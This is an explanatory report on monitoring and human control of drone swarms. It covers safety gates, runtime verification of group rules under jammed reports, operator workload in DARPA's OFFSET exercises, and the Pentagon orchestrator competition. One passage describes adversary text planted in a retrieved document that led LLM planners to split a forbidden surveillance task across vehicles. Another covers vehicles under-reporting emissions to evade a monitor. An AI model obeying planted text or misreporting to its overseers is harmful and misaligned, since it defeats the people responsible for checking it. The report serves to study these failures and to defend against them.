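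The November 2026 test was a simulation in which software stood in for the board and only an independent gate could stop a compromised program. In each of ten runs without the gate, about 18 unsafe commands reached the autopilot, and the drone hit a building at nearly 5 metres per second. In ten runs with the gate, no unsafe commands reached the autopilot, and the drone stopped about 6 metres short of the building.

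The Mälardalen design passes part of this test because its monitor sends orders to the flight computer without going through the mission software. But the flight computer must still carry out those orders, and the faults in the team's reliability model are flight-computer faults. The second flight computer is therefore as important to the argument as the monitor.

The simulation also showed that the board depends on a working clock, a weakness that analog circuits would avoid. When the researchers held the simulated board's clock at zero, the board treated every sensor reading as out of date and grounded a healthy vehicle in all ten runs. When they froze the clock at a plausible time, the board kept using the last readings from sensors that had stopped, though it still reacted to a new reading that showed an obstacle too close. The Mälardalen monitor also needs a reliable clock, because it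 uses a time-out to detect a lost link.

The researchers calculated that ten runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 28%. The simulated board also shared a computer with the software it was supposed to restrain. The experiment supports the placement of the gate, but only hardware tests can show whether a physical board would survive an attack on the rest of the drone.

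An analog board can also respond in fewer ways than a digital monitor. It can block a command, but it cannot choose a landing site or work out how to fly on four motors, and cutting power in the air may cause the crash it was meant to prevent. A drone could carry both a digital monitor to manage recovery and a few analog limits set wide enough not to interfere with it.

Neither would necessarily prevent the collision in an early version of the simulation. The mission software kept reissuing the same mission, each time choosing the drone nearest to the target. As the target moved, the software alternated between two drones until both were chasing it at the same height and collided. Their safety boards were working, but each relied on a single forward-pointing range sensor, and the drones approached each other from outside its beam. After the impact, the tilt limit triggered a veto, but holding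 a position could not right an overturned drone.

The researchers concluded that a real board needs sensors covering every direction and must act directly on the motors. Changing the mission software to assign each target only once fixed the fault in the simulation.

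## A simulated mission in which every vehicle complies and the group breaks the rules

Each Mälardalen monitor protects one drone and does not check a mission's rules for the whole group. In July 2026, Kekatos and colleagues simulated a surveillance mission in which three aircraft and one ground vehicle broke three group rules, but none of the vehicles' own monitors reported a violation.

The mission order required the vehicles to monitor two sectors and stay out of a restricted zone. It also forbade them to assemble or transmit a complete profile of one facility without approval from command. On each vehicle, a large language model (the type of AI behind chatbots) turned the order into tasks in a fixed format, such as surveying a sector with a camera. Conventional control software then carried out the tasks.

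During the mission, one aircraft retrieved a document in which an adversary had planted misleading text. The planners treated the text as guidance and divided the forbidden collection among the four vehicles, giving each a task that the rules allowed on its own. One recorded the facility's coordinates, another took images, a third gathered information on its communications, and the fourth mapped its access routes.

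A planner that accepts only a fixed list of commands would have ignored the planted text. Language models are useful on such missions because they interpret free text, and the adversary exploited that ability. In a separate study, the team tried seven planners and found some much easier to mislead than others. But a group could break the same rule without an adversary, for example if four planners divided a survey of the facility among themselves to finish it sooner.

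### Three levels and three rules

The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) define their subject as observing a running system and raising an alarm when something goes wrong, or confirming that the system behaves as specified. Kekatos and colleagues do this at three levels. A vehicle monitor checks one vehicle's record, including whether it used an approved sensor and kept to its limits. A squad monitor checks a few nearby vehicles, for example to count how many are in one zone or to find two with the same task. The mission monitor combines reports from all the vehicles and checks the three rules that they broke as a group.

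The first rule forbids a combination. Let C₁ to C₄ be the kinds of information that the four vehicles have collected on the facility within a set period. The group breaks the rule if command has not approved the collection and

C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ C₃ ∪ C₄ ⊇ {coordinates, images, communications, access routes}

The left side pools what the vehicles have collected, and ⊇ means that the pool contains everything on the right.

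The second rule limits the group's radio emissions, which an enemy could detect. If eᵢ is the number of bytes that vehicle i transmits in the period and B is the group's budget, the group breaks the rule when

e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄ > B

The third rule requires authorisation before entry to a sensitive zone. A vehicle that enters at time t breaks the rule unless command authorised the entry between t − W and t, where W is how long an authorisation stays valid. This is the weakest example of a group rule, because a vehicle that received a copy of every authorisation could check it alone.

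### Four vehicles under their limits and a group over its budget

In the simulation, each of the four vehicles may transmit up to 500 bytes, and the group may transmit up to 900 in total. If each vehicle sends 300 bytes, it is 200 under its own limit, but the group has sent 1,200 bytes, which is 300 over the group limit. No vehicle's monitor can detect this, because each has only the figure for its own vehicle.

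The team also divided the same 1,200 bytes among different numbers of vehicles:

| Vehicles | Bytes each | Vehicle monitors (limit 500) | Mission monitor (budget 900) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 600 | violation | violation |
| 3 | 400 | no violation | violation |
| 4 | 300 | no violation | violation |
| 6 | 200 | no violation | violation |

A commander could avoid the problem by lowering each vehicle's limit to 225 bytes, since four vehicles at that limit would send exactly 900. But then a vehicle with a large image to send could not use the others' unused allowance. Banning the collection of any one of the four kinds of information would also make the complete profile impossible, but it would rule out some surveys that the rules now allow. Monitoring the group keeps that flexibility but depends on reports getting through.

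### Missing reports and false all-clears

Suppose jamming blocks one of the four reports of 300 bytes. If the mission monitor counts the missing report as zero, it gets a total of 900, which is within the budget, and reports no violation. Kekatos and colleagues call this a silent false all-clear. They consider such a monitor worse than none, because the commander receives an assurance that looks the same as a true one.

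Their verdicts therefore have two parts. The first is "violation", "no violation" or "unknown". The second grades the evidence as complete, out of order, missing some reports, or missing a vehicle altogether. Unless the evidence is complete, the system changes "no violation" to "unknown". It keeps "violation", because the reports that have arrived can be enough to prove one. If three vehicles have already sent 950 bytes, the fourth can only add to the total. The verdict also names the vehicles that contributed to the breach.

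Two of the three rules are broken only if command has not given approval, so a further message could overturn an apparent violation. The team overlooks this and treats violations of all three rules as final. If command authorised an entry but the message was lost, the reports that did arrive would show a violation that never happened. To report a breach of either rule safely, the monitor also needs evidence that it has received all of command's messages.

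The system finds missing evidence in two ways. It numbers the reports, so if number 7 follows number 5, number 6 is missing. It also uses a clock at the mission monitor to flag any vehicle that has been silent for too long. The clock has to be at the monitor because jamming that blocks a vehicle's reports would also block its heartbeat signal. *A SysML v2 Domain Library for ROS2 Robot Architectures* (2026) applies similar logic to the software inside a single robot. It also uses pass, fail and unknown, and warns that a missing reply to one query does not prove that a component is absent.

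*Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, November 2026) proves that some "unknown" verdicts are unavoidable. Suppose a monitor has received reports of three of the four items in the forbidden profile. The fourth vehicle may have collected the last item and had its report jammed, or it may have collected nothing. The monitor has the same messages in both cases. If it must answer by a deadline, "no violation" is wrong in the first case and "violation" is wrong in the second. A monitor that always answers on time and is never wrong must therefore be able to answer "unknown".

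Unknown verdicts also become more common as the group grows, because under this scheme one incomplete set of reports prevents an all-clear. If each vehicle's evidence is complete 99% of the time, independently of the others, the evidence for all four is complete 96% of the time. For 100 vehicles, the figure is 37%.

### Tests with lost reports and jammed vehicles

The main experiment compared three arrangements on the mission with three violations. The team ran the mission without faults, with one report lost, and with all of one vehicle's transmissions jammed, for a total of nine violations to find.

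| Monitoring | No fault | One report lost | One vehicle jammed | False all-clears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle monitors only | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 9 |
| Mission monitor, ordinary messaging | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 |
| Mission monitor that tracks missing evidence | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3, 1 unknown | 1 of 3, 2 unknown | 0 |

The mission monitor found six of the nine violations with or without tracking the missing evidence, but tracking it led the monitor to mark the other three as unknown instead of clearing them. The monitor's perfect score in the run without faults means little, because the team used that run of its own system to define the correct answers.

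The pattern held for three other kinds of mission rule: a limit on the data sent out, a limit on the number of aircraft in one zone, and a ban on completing a sequence of steps. The four missions contained 18 violations in total. Ordinary messaging led to nine false all-clears, while tracking the evidence led to none.

In 500 randomised missions, the evidence-tracking system detected every planted violation when all the reports arrived. When one relevant report was lost, ordinary messaging gave a false all-clear every time. This is to be expected, because the forbidden profile needs all four items and losing any one hides it.

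Information missing from one squad can also affect the verdict on the whole mission. In another test, six vehicles formed two squads. One squad held three parts of the profile and the other held the fourth. Neither squad had broken the rule, but the mission monitor combined their partial profiles and reported a violation. When the report of the images was lost, the affected squad marked its profile as incomplete and the mission verdict became "unknown". A mission monitor that did not take this mark into account wrongly reported that the rule had not been broken.

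The system raised no false alarms on a permitted version of the mission, or in seven permitted scenarios that resembled violations, such as an approved collection of the full profile. It also raised none when the team repeated the faults on the permitted mission. But those faults removed a vehicle's report or silenced a vehicle, so they did not test the loss of an approval from command.

Messaging caused little delay. Across 1,000 events on real messaging software, the median time from an event to a verdict was 3.7 milliseconds, or 42 milliseconds when the link dropped a tenth of the messages and had to resend them. Checking the rules for a simulated group of 1,000 vehicles took 1.2 milliseconds. Detecting that a vehicle had gone silent took much longer. In 300 missions with irregular delays, a two-second limit wrongly flagged a working vehicle about 2.9 times per mission. A five-second limit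 did so about once every two missions and detected jamming in about four seconds. A ten-second limit produced no wrong flags but took about nine seconds to detect jamming.

The team also tested whether noisy emissions measurements could distinguish missions over the budget from missions under it. Across 400 missions, the group total scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, while one vehicle's figure scored 0.50. This probably overstates the difference, which depends on how the simulation divided emissions among the vehicles. If they had shared the emissions equally, one vehicle's figure would have risen with the total and scored about 0.85 with the same noise.

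### When part of the monitoring system is lost

The November paper tested harder faults in the same simulated mission, and some of them defeated parts of the July design. One was the loss of a vehicle's last report, which numbering cannot reveal because a gap shows only when a later report arrives. To fix this, each vehicle sends a regular summary that gives the number of its latest report. The summary took 24 bytes in each reporting period, compared with 340 for the reports. False all-clears fell from 25 of 72 checks without the summary to none of 69 with it.

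Vehicles that leave the group cause a different problem. If a vehicle responsible for a sector goes quiet, it may have left and stopped watching the sector, or it may still be watching while its reports are jammed. In six simulated missions, a monitor that assumed a silent vehicle had left gave 24 false all-clears. One that assumed the vehicle was still there gave none, but it left unresolved 27 checks that a record of the departure would have settled. When vehicles reported joining and leaving in the same numbered messages as everything else, both errors disappeared.

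The most serious fault was the destruction of a squad coordinator, the computer that collects and forwards a squad's reports. In the July design, the coordinator also numbered the reports. If it was destroyed with reports still waiting to be forwarded, its replacement started a new sequence, and nothing showed that reports were missing. Kekatos and colleagues destroyed a coordinator at six different moments, and every run produced false all-clears, which continued for the rest of the mission unless the vehicles sent the lost reports again. When each vehicle numbered its own reports, the false all-clears ended sooner but still occurred.

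The false all-clears stopped only when each verdict was limited to the period for which every vehicle had confirmed that its reports were complete. This delayed the verdicts by about four checks. To recover the lost reports, vehicles also had to keep copies until the mission monitor itself confirmed receipt. The July result of no false all-clears was accurate for the faults in that test, but a single well-aimed attack on a coordinator could have produced one.

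### What the monitor cannot detect

Someone has to write each rule before the mission. A profile with three of the four items is permitted, although it might be nearly as useful as the complete one. The rule also covers a limited period, so it would miss collection spread over separate missions. Rules about the connections between vehicles are harder to check. *Monitoring Spatially Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems with Alternating Finite Automata* (2025) notes that the number of possible routes through a network can grow explosively, and limits how far its search goes.

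The system also assumes that vehicles report truthfully. In one extra test, the vehicles sent 1,200 bytes but reported only 800, so the group appeared to be within its budget. An independent radio receiver measured the true total and revealed the breach. When the team jammed the receiver, the verdict became "unknown". A radio receiver also cannot show what a camera has photographed, so a commander who doubts the vehicles' reports needs a separate source of evidence for each rule.

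All the vehicles were simulated. The team repeated the mission with four copters in a flight simulator and got the same verdicts, but acknowledges in the November paper that the correct answers used for comparison came from essentially the same rule-checking code, run on a complete record. The experiments therefore test whether evidence reaches the rule-checking code, and would not reveal a badly written rule.

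The mission monitor also reports a forbidden profile only after the vehicles have collected the last item, and it cannot control them. The squad level already records partial profiles, so a designer could have it hold any task that would supply the last item until command approves.

### Group rules in office software, drone fleets and bicycle sharing

Wu and Gong (2026), in *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, tested a system that checks actions in advance, for AI assistants in different departments of a company. In the main example, a research assistant logs a software repair under the name of a secret project. A marketing assistant, which has no information that the name is secret, puts it in an email to customers. In 160 cases where the assistants could together break company policy, they did so between 14% and 98% of the time, depending on which of eight language models they used.

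Their system attaches restrictions to information as it passes between departments and checks each action before it happens. It cut the violation rates to between 3% and 6%, but its published accuracy figures imply that it also blocked about a quarter of the 40 legitimate cases. Kekatos and colleagues had no false alarms in seven permitted scenarios, but seven are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of one in four.

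Sharing records can help more harmless tasks succeed. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, set up 119 scenarios in which a questioner could combine harmless answers from several AI agents, in some cases to work out private information. When each agent tried to guess the questioner's aim alone, they blocked 89% to 97% of the sensitive questions, but only 53% to 62% of the harmless tasks succeeded. When they shared a record of the questions and any one of them could refuse, they blocked 86% to 90% of the sensitive questions, and 66% to 70% of the harmless tasks succeeded.

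With physical vehicles, a good result for one can be very weak evidence about the rest. In *STL-GO*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025) simulated drones that had to stay at least 0.3 miles apart. With 50 drones, a check on one drone passed 59 times out of 81, while a check on the whole group never passed. Some individual drones broke the rule each time, so this was not a group-level violation in the strict sense. With 500 drones, the group check took about 86 milliseconds, roughly 500 times as long as the check on one drone.

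Zhao and colleagues also applied their method to 31 days of records from a bicycle-sharing scheme in Jersey City. One rule was meant to stop bicycles from piling up around a busy station. The full data showed that the rule held on 12 days and failed on 19. A monitor with data only from nearby stations confirmed that the rule held on the 12 days, but returned "unknown" for all 19 days when it failed. For a second rule, about finding a bicycle nearby, the monitor returned "unknown" once, on a day when the rule held. Across both rules, a supervisor who took "unknown" to mean "probably fine" would have been wrong in 19 of 20 cases.

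## One operator in charge of a large mixed fleet

An "unknown" verdict from a mission monitor helps only if a person has time to investigate it. The best field evidence on how much time a supervisor has comes from OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held six exercises at urban training sites. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports the workload of the people who commanded one team's swarm at the last exercise, in November 2021. The data support a narrower claim than the paper's answer to its title, "Yes!", which Oregon State University repeated in the headline *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*.

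### The swarm at Fort Campbell

The team's swarm mixed small wheeled robots with multirotor drones that cost between about $750 and $3,900 each. At the last exercise it had up to 139 drones, 44 ground robots and 100 simulated vehicles, which took orders in the same way as the real ones. The swarm had to search a mock town, work out where a high-value target was and secure it. Printed tags represented clues, bombs and people. A hostile tag could "neutralise" a robot over Bluetooth, and the robot then had to find a "medic" or return to the launch area.

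The commander wore a virtual reality headset in a room with no view of the vehicles and gave orders called tactics, such as surveying the outside of a building. A program called the dispatcher turned each tactic into instructions and chose which vehicles to send, unless the commander had named them. The team wrote a mission plan beforehand, and the commander could start each phase with one signal. On 16 November, with official visitors watching, a plan with only eight tactics was supposed to launch all 91 physical vehicles at once, but 74 went out in the first 35 minutes.

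Software estimated the commander's workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. It combined cognitive, auditory, speech, physical and visual workload, using readings from a chest strap, a microphone and a noise meter. Over 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 estimates reached the threshold. That is 3.1%, or about half an hour in 17 hours. (The paper gives 3.2%, apparently because it divided by the number of normal estimates.)

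The researchers could not measure visual workload because no eye tracker would fit with the headset. They instead used an average from a model of one person supervising one large drone. This estimate could not rise when the commander had more to look at, even though the job was mostly looking. Stress also seems to have inflated the physical part of the workload score. There were only two commanders, and both had helped build the system.

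Differences between shifts are more informative than the average:

| Shift | Vehicles available | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 13:00 | 80 simulated | 0.9% |
| 11 November, 15:00 | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 14 November | about 90 physical, plus simulated | 0.5% |
| 16 November, visitors' day | 91 physical, 30 simulated added later | 7.7% |
| 18 November, 13:30 | 140 physical, 50 simulated | 0%, with two commanders |

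The same commander ran both shifts on 11 November, in a hotel conference room because of rain. That commander had less than a third as many vehicles but was overloaded about 11 times as often. The longest continuous overload of the exercise, just over four minutes, came on 17 November, when the network kept failing and the other commander was trying to give orders to 30 simulated vehicles. On visitors' day, more than half of the overload readings came in the 35 minutes when guests were watching. Workload seems to have depended more on what was going wrong and who was watching than on the size of the swarm.

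The figure of "one hundred robots" also needs qualifying. The commander on visitors' day deployed 103 different vehicles after the guests had left, but by then the swarm included simulated ones. The only shift in the table with more than 100 physical vehicles had two commanders, and the researchers recorded the workload of just one of them.

The commander also had help. Safety spotters stood in the field, other people changed batteries, and somebody had to walk through the launch area with a device that revived neutralised drones. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), about another OFFSET swarm, explicitly lists five human roles, including a "swarm health engineer" who monitors the network and the condition of each vehicle. In that team, the commander did not command the swarm directly, and a separate operator turned the plan into tactics.

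### What the commander could not see or correct

The vehicles communicated over a mobile phone network that needed a clear line to the base station, so the commander regularly lost contact with some of them, and with any that went indoors. At one point the position data were at least half a minute old, long enough for a drone flying at 5 metres per second to travel 150 metres. One commander told Adams and colleagues "We were flying blind" and said they had kept assigning tasks despite knowing that neither the display nor the dispatcher had accurate positions.

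The worst case came on 17 November, in gusts of up to 28 miles per hour. The commander launched a mission plan at 13:31, and drones of one older model began to fall out of the sky almost at once. Teammates asked for a recall, but only the commander had authority over the swarm, and the commander could not order the drones home until the display received their position data. The recall began at 13:37, about six minutes after the launch. The researchers think the wind probably tilted the drones past a set limit. If so, this was a common-cause failure like the one in Melbourne.

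Even when the data came through, they did not always include what the commander needed to know. The highest workload reading of the exercise came as the commander tried to work out which drones were still stuck over the launch area, and whether those coming back had finished their tasks or been knocked out. Drones flew home automatically in both cases. Similarly, the commander's longest overload that day came from trying to establish how many vehicles were still active and how many needed new batteries.

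The mission plan was also hard to correct. One commander said there was no real way to amend it as new threats appeared, so the commanders issued separate tactics instead. When the swarm included simulated vehicles, the dispatcher would assign real and simulated drones to the same order. The commander once had to pick out only the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could launch a real drone near the safety crew.

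### Estimating how many vehicles one person can handle

Adams told IEEE Spectrum that earlier theories and experiments had found that a person's workload rose with the number of ground robots, and that performance often fell as a result. Researchers call the limit fan-out. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, define it as the number of robots a person can reasonably supervise at a required level of performance. A common estimate is

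fan-out = NT / IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to attend to it. If a drone can search alone for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, one operator can handle seven drones, a fan-out of 7. The operator leaves the first drone, spends 10 seconds on each of the other six, and gets back to the first as its 60 seconds run out.

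If an operator spent 10 seconds on each of 100 vehicles in turn, each vehicle would have to manage alone for 990 seconds, or 16.5 minutes. The drones at Fort Campbell had 10 to 20 minutes of battery life, so a commander working this way would have attended to each one about once per flight. The commanders coped because they mostly gave orders to groups. An operator with a fan-out of 7 who commands groups of 12 can have 84 vehicles at work, but only until something goes wrong inside a group and the operator has to deal with its members one by one.

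The formula assumes that vehicles need help one at a time. If the seven drones instead need it at random, with the same average times, a standard queueing model in which both times are exponentially distributed gives an average wait of 16 seconds for the operator, even though the operator is idle for nearly a fifth of the time. A hovering drone can usually wait that long, but one flying at 15 metres per second on a bad route will travel 240 metres in that time. If a gust makes all seven need help at once, the last waits a minute, and with 100 drones it would wait 16.5 minutes.

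The estimate is also too high when vehicles depend on one another. Suppose that, half the time, solving one drone's problem creates a problem for another, perhaps because its new route blocks a neighbour. Each original problem then takes an average of 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20 seconds, and the fan-out drops from 7 to 4. In a crowded area, more vehicles mean more of these knock-on problems, so the neglect time falls as the fleet grows. At Fort Campbell, launching many vehicles at once left many of them blocked. They tried to find their own way out, and the commander could "nudge" those that stayed stuck.

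Hunt and colleagues conclude that there is no universal limit on how many vehicles one person can control, because the limit varies with the task, the controls and the behaviour of the swarm. A supplier's claim of 50 vehicles per operator therefore means little unless the supplier also states the conditions, above all how many vehicles can fail at once.

### When the operator stops checking

Most studies keep the number of robots constant, but in practice robots fail or join late. Hunt and colleagues tested the effect of varying the number on 34 volunteers recruited online. Each volunteer watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the volunteer then reported its colour and how hard the task had felt. The first 16 people saw between 4 and 20 drones, and the number changed by at most two from one clip to the next. The other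 18 saw between 8 and 24, and the number changed by up to 16.

Small changes in the number of drones made little difference to accuracy, but after a small decrease the task tended to feel harder than it did for people who had been watching the smaller number all along. After jumps of eight or more, accuracy fell when drones were added and improved when they were removed. The researchers had predicted that large jumps would also shift perceived workload more than small ones. The shifts were smaller instead, which they interpret as a mental reset. That is possible, but they arrived at this explanation after the result contradicted their prediction.

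For a real fleet, the most important result is the drop in accuracy after a large increase in workload. An operator who takes over a colleague's vehicles after a breakdown may be least reliable just when those vehicles need attention. The clips were very simple, though, and Hunt and colleagues note that software could do most of this watching. The operator would then spend more time assigning tasks and handling unforeseen problems, which the experiment did not cover.

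Those are the conditions for automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes, or to assume all is well when it raises no alarm. It often accompanies a loss of situation awareness, an accurate grasp of what the vehicles are doing and what is likely to happen next. Neither Adams and colleagues nor Hunt and colleagues tested for automation bias, which would require giving operators a wrong plan or a false all-clear and counting how many noticed.

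The results from Fort Campbell suggest why the bias would be hard to avoid. One commander felt "red lined" when they could not rely on the dispatcher and had to choose vehicles individually. So the commanders' workload was manageable largely because they trusted the dispatcher. A workload score cannot show whether that trust was deserved, because it would have been just as low if the dispatcher had picked an unsuitable drone and nobody had noticed.

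Checking also takes time that a busy operator doesn't have. During one especially busy minute on visitors' day, the commander created and issued 14 tactics. If an orchestrator proposed tasks at that rate, a person who had to approve each one would have about four seconds to read it, look at the map and decide whether to approve it.

Putting more data on the screen may not help. The Melbourne pilots missed the wind reading on their screen. Summaries such as heat maps can reduce workload, but Hunt and colleagues point out that operators often still need access to individual robots to diagnose a fault. Diagnosing it will be harder for an operator who has spent two hours looking at a summary than for one who has followed the robots throughout.

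### The Pentagon's orchestrator competition

On 13 January 2026 the Pentagon opened a competition for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, with up to $100 million in awards. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) ran it with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had taken over Replicator's work. Companies had 12 days to apply. Those selected would face a series of increasingly difficult "sprints", and any that failed one would be eliminated, according to DIU (2026). No company could join after the first sprint, and those that performed well would move straight to further contracts.

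The competition's sponsors wanted an orchestrator that takes orders by voice, text or touch and works with any type of vehicle. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who then led the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, said people should command it in plain language, "not by clicking through menus or programming behaviors". Each drone currently needs at least one trained operator to steer it in all but the simplest tasks (Breaking Defense, 2026). The orchestrator would in theory let a service member with no special training direct a whole group. The commanders at Fort Campbell, by comparison, had worked on their project for four years and spent several hours a week using the controls.

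The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* describes a six-month competition in five phases, from software development to real-world tests, with target acquisition and engagement in the later phases. The Pentagon called part of this "launch to termination", according to UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*.

That scope made some AI companies uneasy. Google's entry was among the successful ones, but the company withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, according to records cited in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing". A spokesperson later said that the company wanted to focus on work where its models were most effective, but did not answer questions about the review. Anthropic also applied, but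 the Pentagon did not select it.

OpenAI remained in the trial on a team led by the vehicle software company Applied Intuition, but limited its role. Its models would translate a commander's spoken orders into digital instructions. Two people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the models would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets (*OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial*, 2026). SpaceX and xAI, by contrast, expected to work together on the entire project.

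Some defence officials wanted a similar limit for everyone. According to a report carried by ArcaMax, they thought generative AI should only translate, not control the drones' behaviour. Several people worried about what could happen if the AI turned speech into operational decisions without a person involved.

How much it helps to restrict a model to translating orders depends on the order. "Left" needs little translation, although the software still has to settle whether it means the operator's left or the drone's. Donovan wanted commanders to state the effects they want, with constraints, timing and priorities. Software that translates "keep the road clear until the convoy has passed" has to decide which stretch of road is meant, what counts as an obstruction and how the drones may deal with one. A model that only translates can therefore still make important decisions, unless a person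 or another part of the system checks them.

The competition was due to end in the summer but was still running in November. On 19 November the Pentagon said the programme had advanced, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), and a Navy SEAL who helps run its office for uncrewed systems said the programme "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations". ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reported that evaluators were running live tests of the entries and that the Pentagon planned to publish the results after the competition.

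The same office has fielded vehicles ahead of the software. During 2026 it supplied US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, with more than 1,300 one-way attack drones and over 100 uncrewed boats and submarines, according to ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026).

### From a spoken order to several vehicles

Scout AI, an American defence company, makes a product of this kind called Fury. In the company's demonstration, Fury coordinated a ground vehicle and several drones on a mission to find a target vehicle. Scout AI says Fury gives each vehicle its task in natural language, follows its progress through video and position data, and changes the plan as the situation develops. When one drone identified the target, Fury redirected the others and arranged the next actions itself. The mission ended with an assessment of the damage.

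Suppose an operator tells such a system, "Find the fuel truck near the depot and hit it, but not if there are people around." Speech recognition has to get the words right, including the "not". The orchestrator then has to determine what counts as "near" and how close a person must be to count as "around". Next, it writes a task for each drone, such as "search the north side of the depot for a fuel truck" for one and "strike the truck when located" for another. If the second task leaves out the condition about people, that drone will have no record of it. Finally, each vehicle's own software has to interpret the sentence it receives.

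This last step is a weakness of sending orders between machines in ordinary language. Anduril's Lattice and the simulated planners in the experiment by Kekatos and colleagues used tasks in a fixed format, which a simple program can check for missing fields. A sentence can give the vehicle details to act on that a fixed format can't include, but if the sentence omits a condition, there is no empty field for a program to detect.

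Small error rates also add up. Suppose speech recognition is right 99% of the time, the orchestrator's plan reflects the order 98% of the time, and each of six vehicles interprets its task correctly 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, every step is right in only 91% of missions. These rates are illustrative and do not describe Fury. If all six vehicles run the same model, several may make the same mistake at once (a common-cause failure).

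Pilots repeat instructions back to air traffic controllers to catch errors of this kind, and an orchestrator could do the same. But if it repeats only its own version of the order, the operator will hear "not if there are people around" and approve a plan in which the drone that strikes doesn't have that condition. The readback would have to come from the tasks the vehicles actually received, preferably drawn on a map with each vehicle's limits.

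A readback at the start also doesn't cover later changes. Fury rearranged the mission after one drone identified the target, with a person "in the loop for supervision", in the company's words. This could mean that the person approved each new action, or only that they could watch and object. With a strike seconds away, whether anyone notices a pedestrian could depend on which of these it was.

### Does an orchestrator give control back?

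Supporters have a reasonable case that an orchestrator improves human control of a large fleet. When every drone has its own pilot and screen, no single person can see what the whole fleet is doing, and a commander who wants to stop everything has to reach each crew. An orchestrator can offer one display and one stop command. It can also apply a limit to the whole fleet, as Scout AI says Fury does with timing, priorities and authority. Donovan insisted that the person must always clearly understand what the system is doing and why. If an orchestrator achieved that, it would improve on a dozen separate crews with radios.

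The objection is that the most consequential decisions move into the software, where the operator is least likely to examine them. When an operator says "search the town", the software chooses which vehicle goes where, which objects deserve attention and which detections appear on the screen. CSIS argues that software should count as a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike.

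The designers of the OFFSET display already made choices of this kind. It showed the commander only the most relevant finds unless the commander asked to see all of them. Hiding the rest did little harm because every object in the exercise carried a printed tag that a camera could easily read. Real trucks and people have no tags, and recognition software will sometimes misidentify them. Adams and colleagues expect that showing how confident the software is in each identification could add to the operator's workload. Designers who want to keep workload low therefore have a reason to hide uncertainty, even though an operator needs to see it before approving a strike.

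On present evidence, an orchestrator probably gives a commander more control over where a fleet goes and when it starts, but less over what it treats as a target. The software could avoid this loss by pausing at a few decisions chosen in advance, such as the final identification of a target, and showing the operator the original image beside its own conclusion. The pauses would slow the mission, and they would have to be few enough for the operator to take each one seriously.

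According to ExecutiveGov, the competition's evaluators looked at whether each entry reduced the operator's workload and could work with a range of vehicles. An orchestrator that showed the operator fewer of its decisions could score better on workload. The evaluators could guard against this by planting errors, such as a dropped condition or a truck of the wrong type, and counting how many the operators caught in time. If operators caught all 60 of 60 planted errors, the share they miss would be below about 5% by the rule of thumb used for the light shows.

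## Who answers for a decision passed down through software

If an operator approves a plan without noticing that the software dropped a condition from it, investigators will still find that operator's name on the order. Whether the operator should answer for the result is harder to say, because a commander set the goal, several companies wrote the software, and officials decided that all of it was fit to use. The main US policy on the subject, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), works best for a single weapon with a single maker, and less well when three separate products contribute to the decision to strike.

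### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator", even if a person supervises it and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. The weapon may find, track and rank targets and time its own shot, as long as a person chooses what to hit.

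For both kinds of weapon, the directive requires that the people in charge be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any use of force, but it does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, says the standard covers decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A commander can meet it by assessing the situation and then deploying a weapon that operates on its own. The standard does not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each strike. US policy also does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

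A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", and that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command. The directive's text supports the claim about responsibility but not the claim that an operator has always been in the loop. This matters after an accident, because the official's description implies a decision that an operator who never saw the target did not make.

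A new autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and from three again before fielding. They check, among other things, that the weapon can keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and that it will otherwise stop or ask for instructions. Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire only at equipment
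- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, with the same limit
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers

The directive also excludes unarmed vehicles and cyber weapons, and it doesn't bind the CIA, which has used armed drones, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out.

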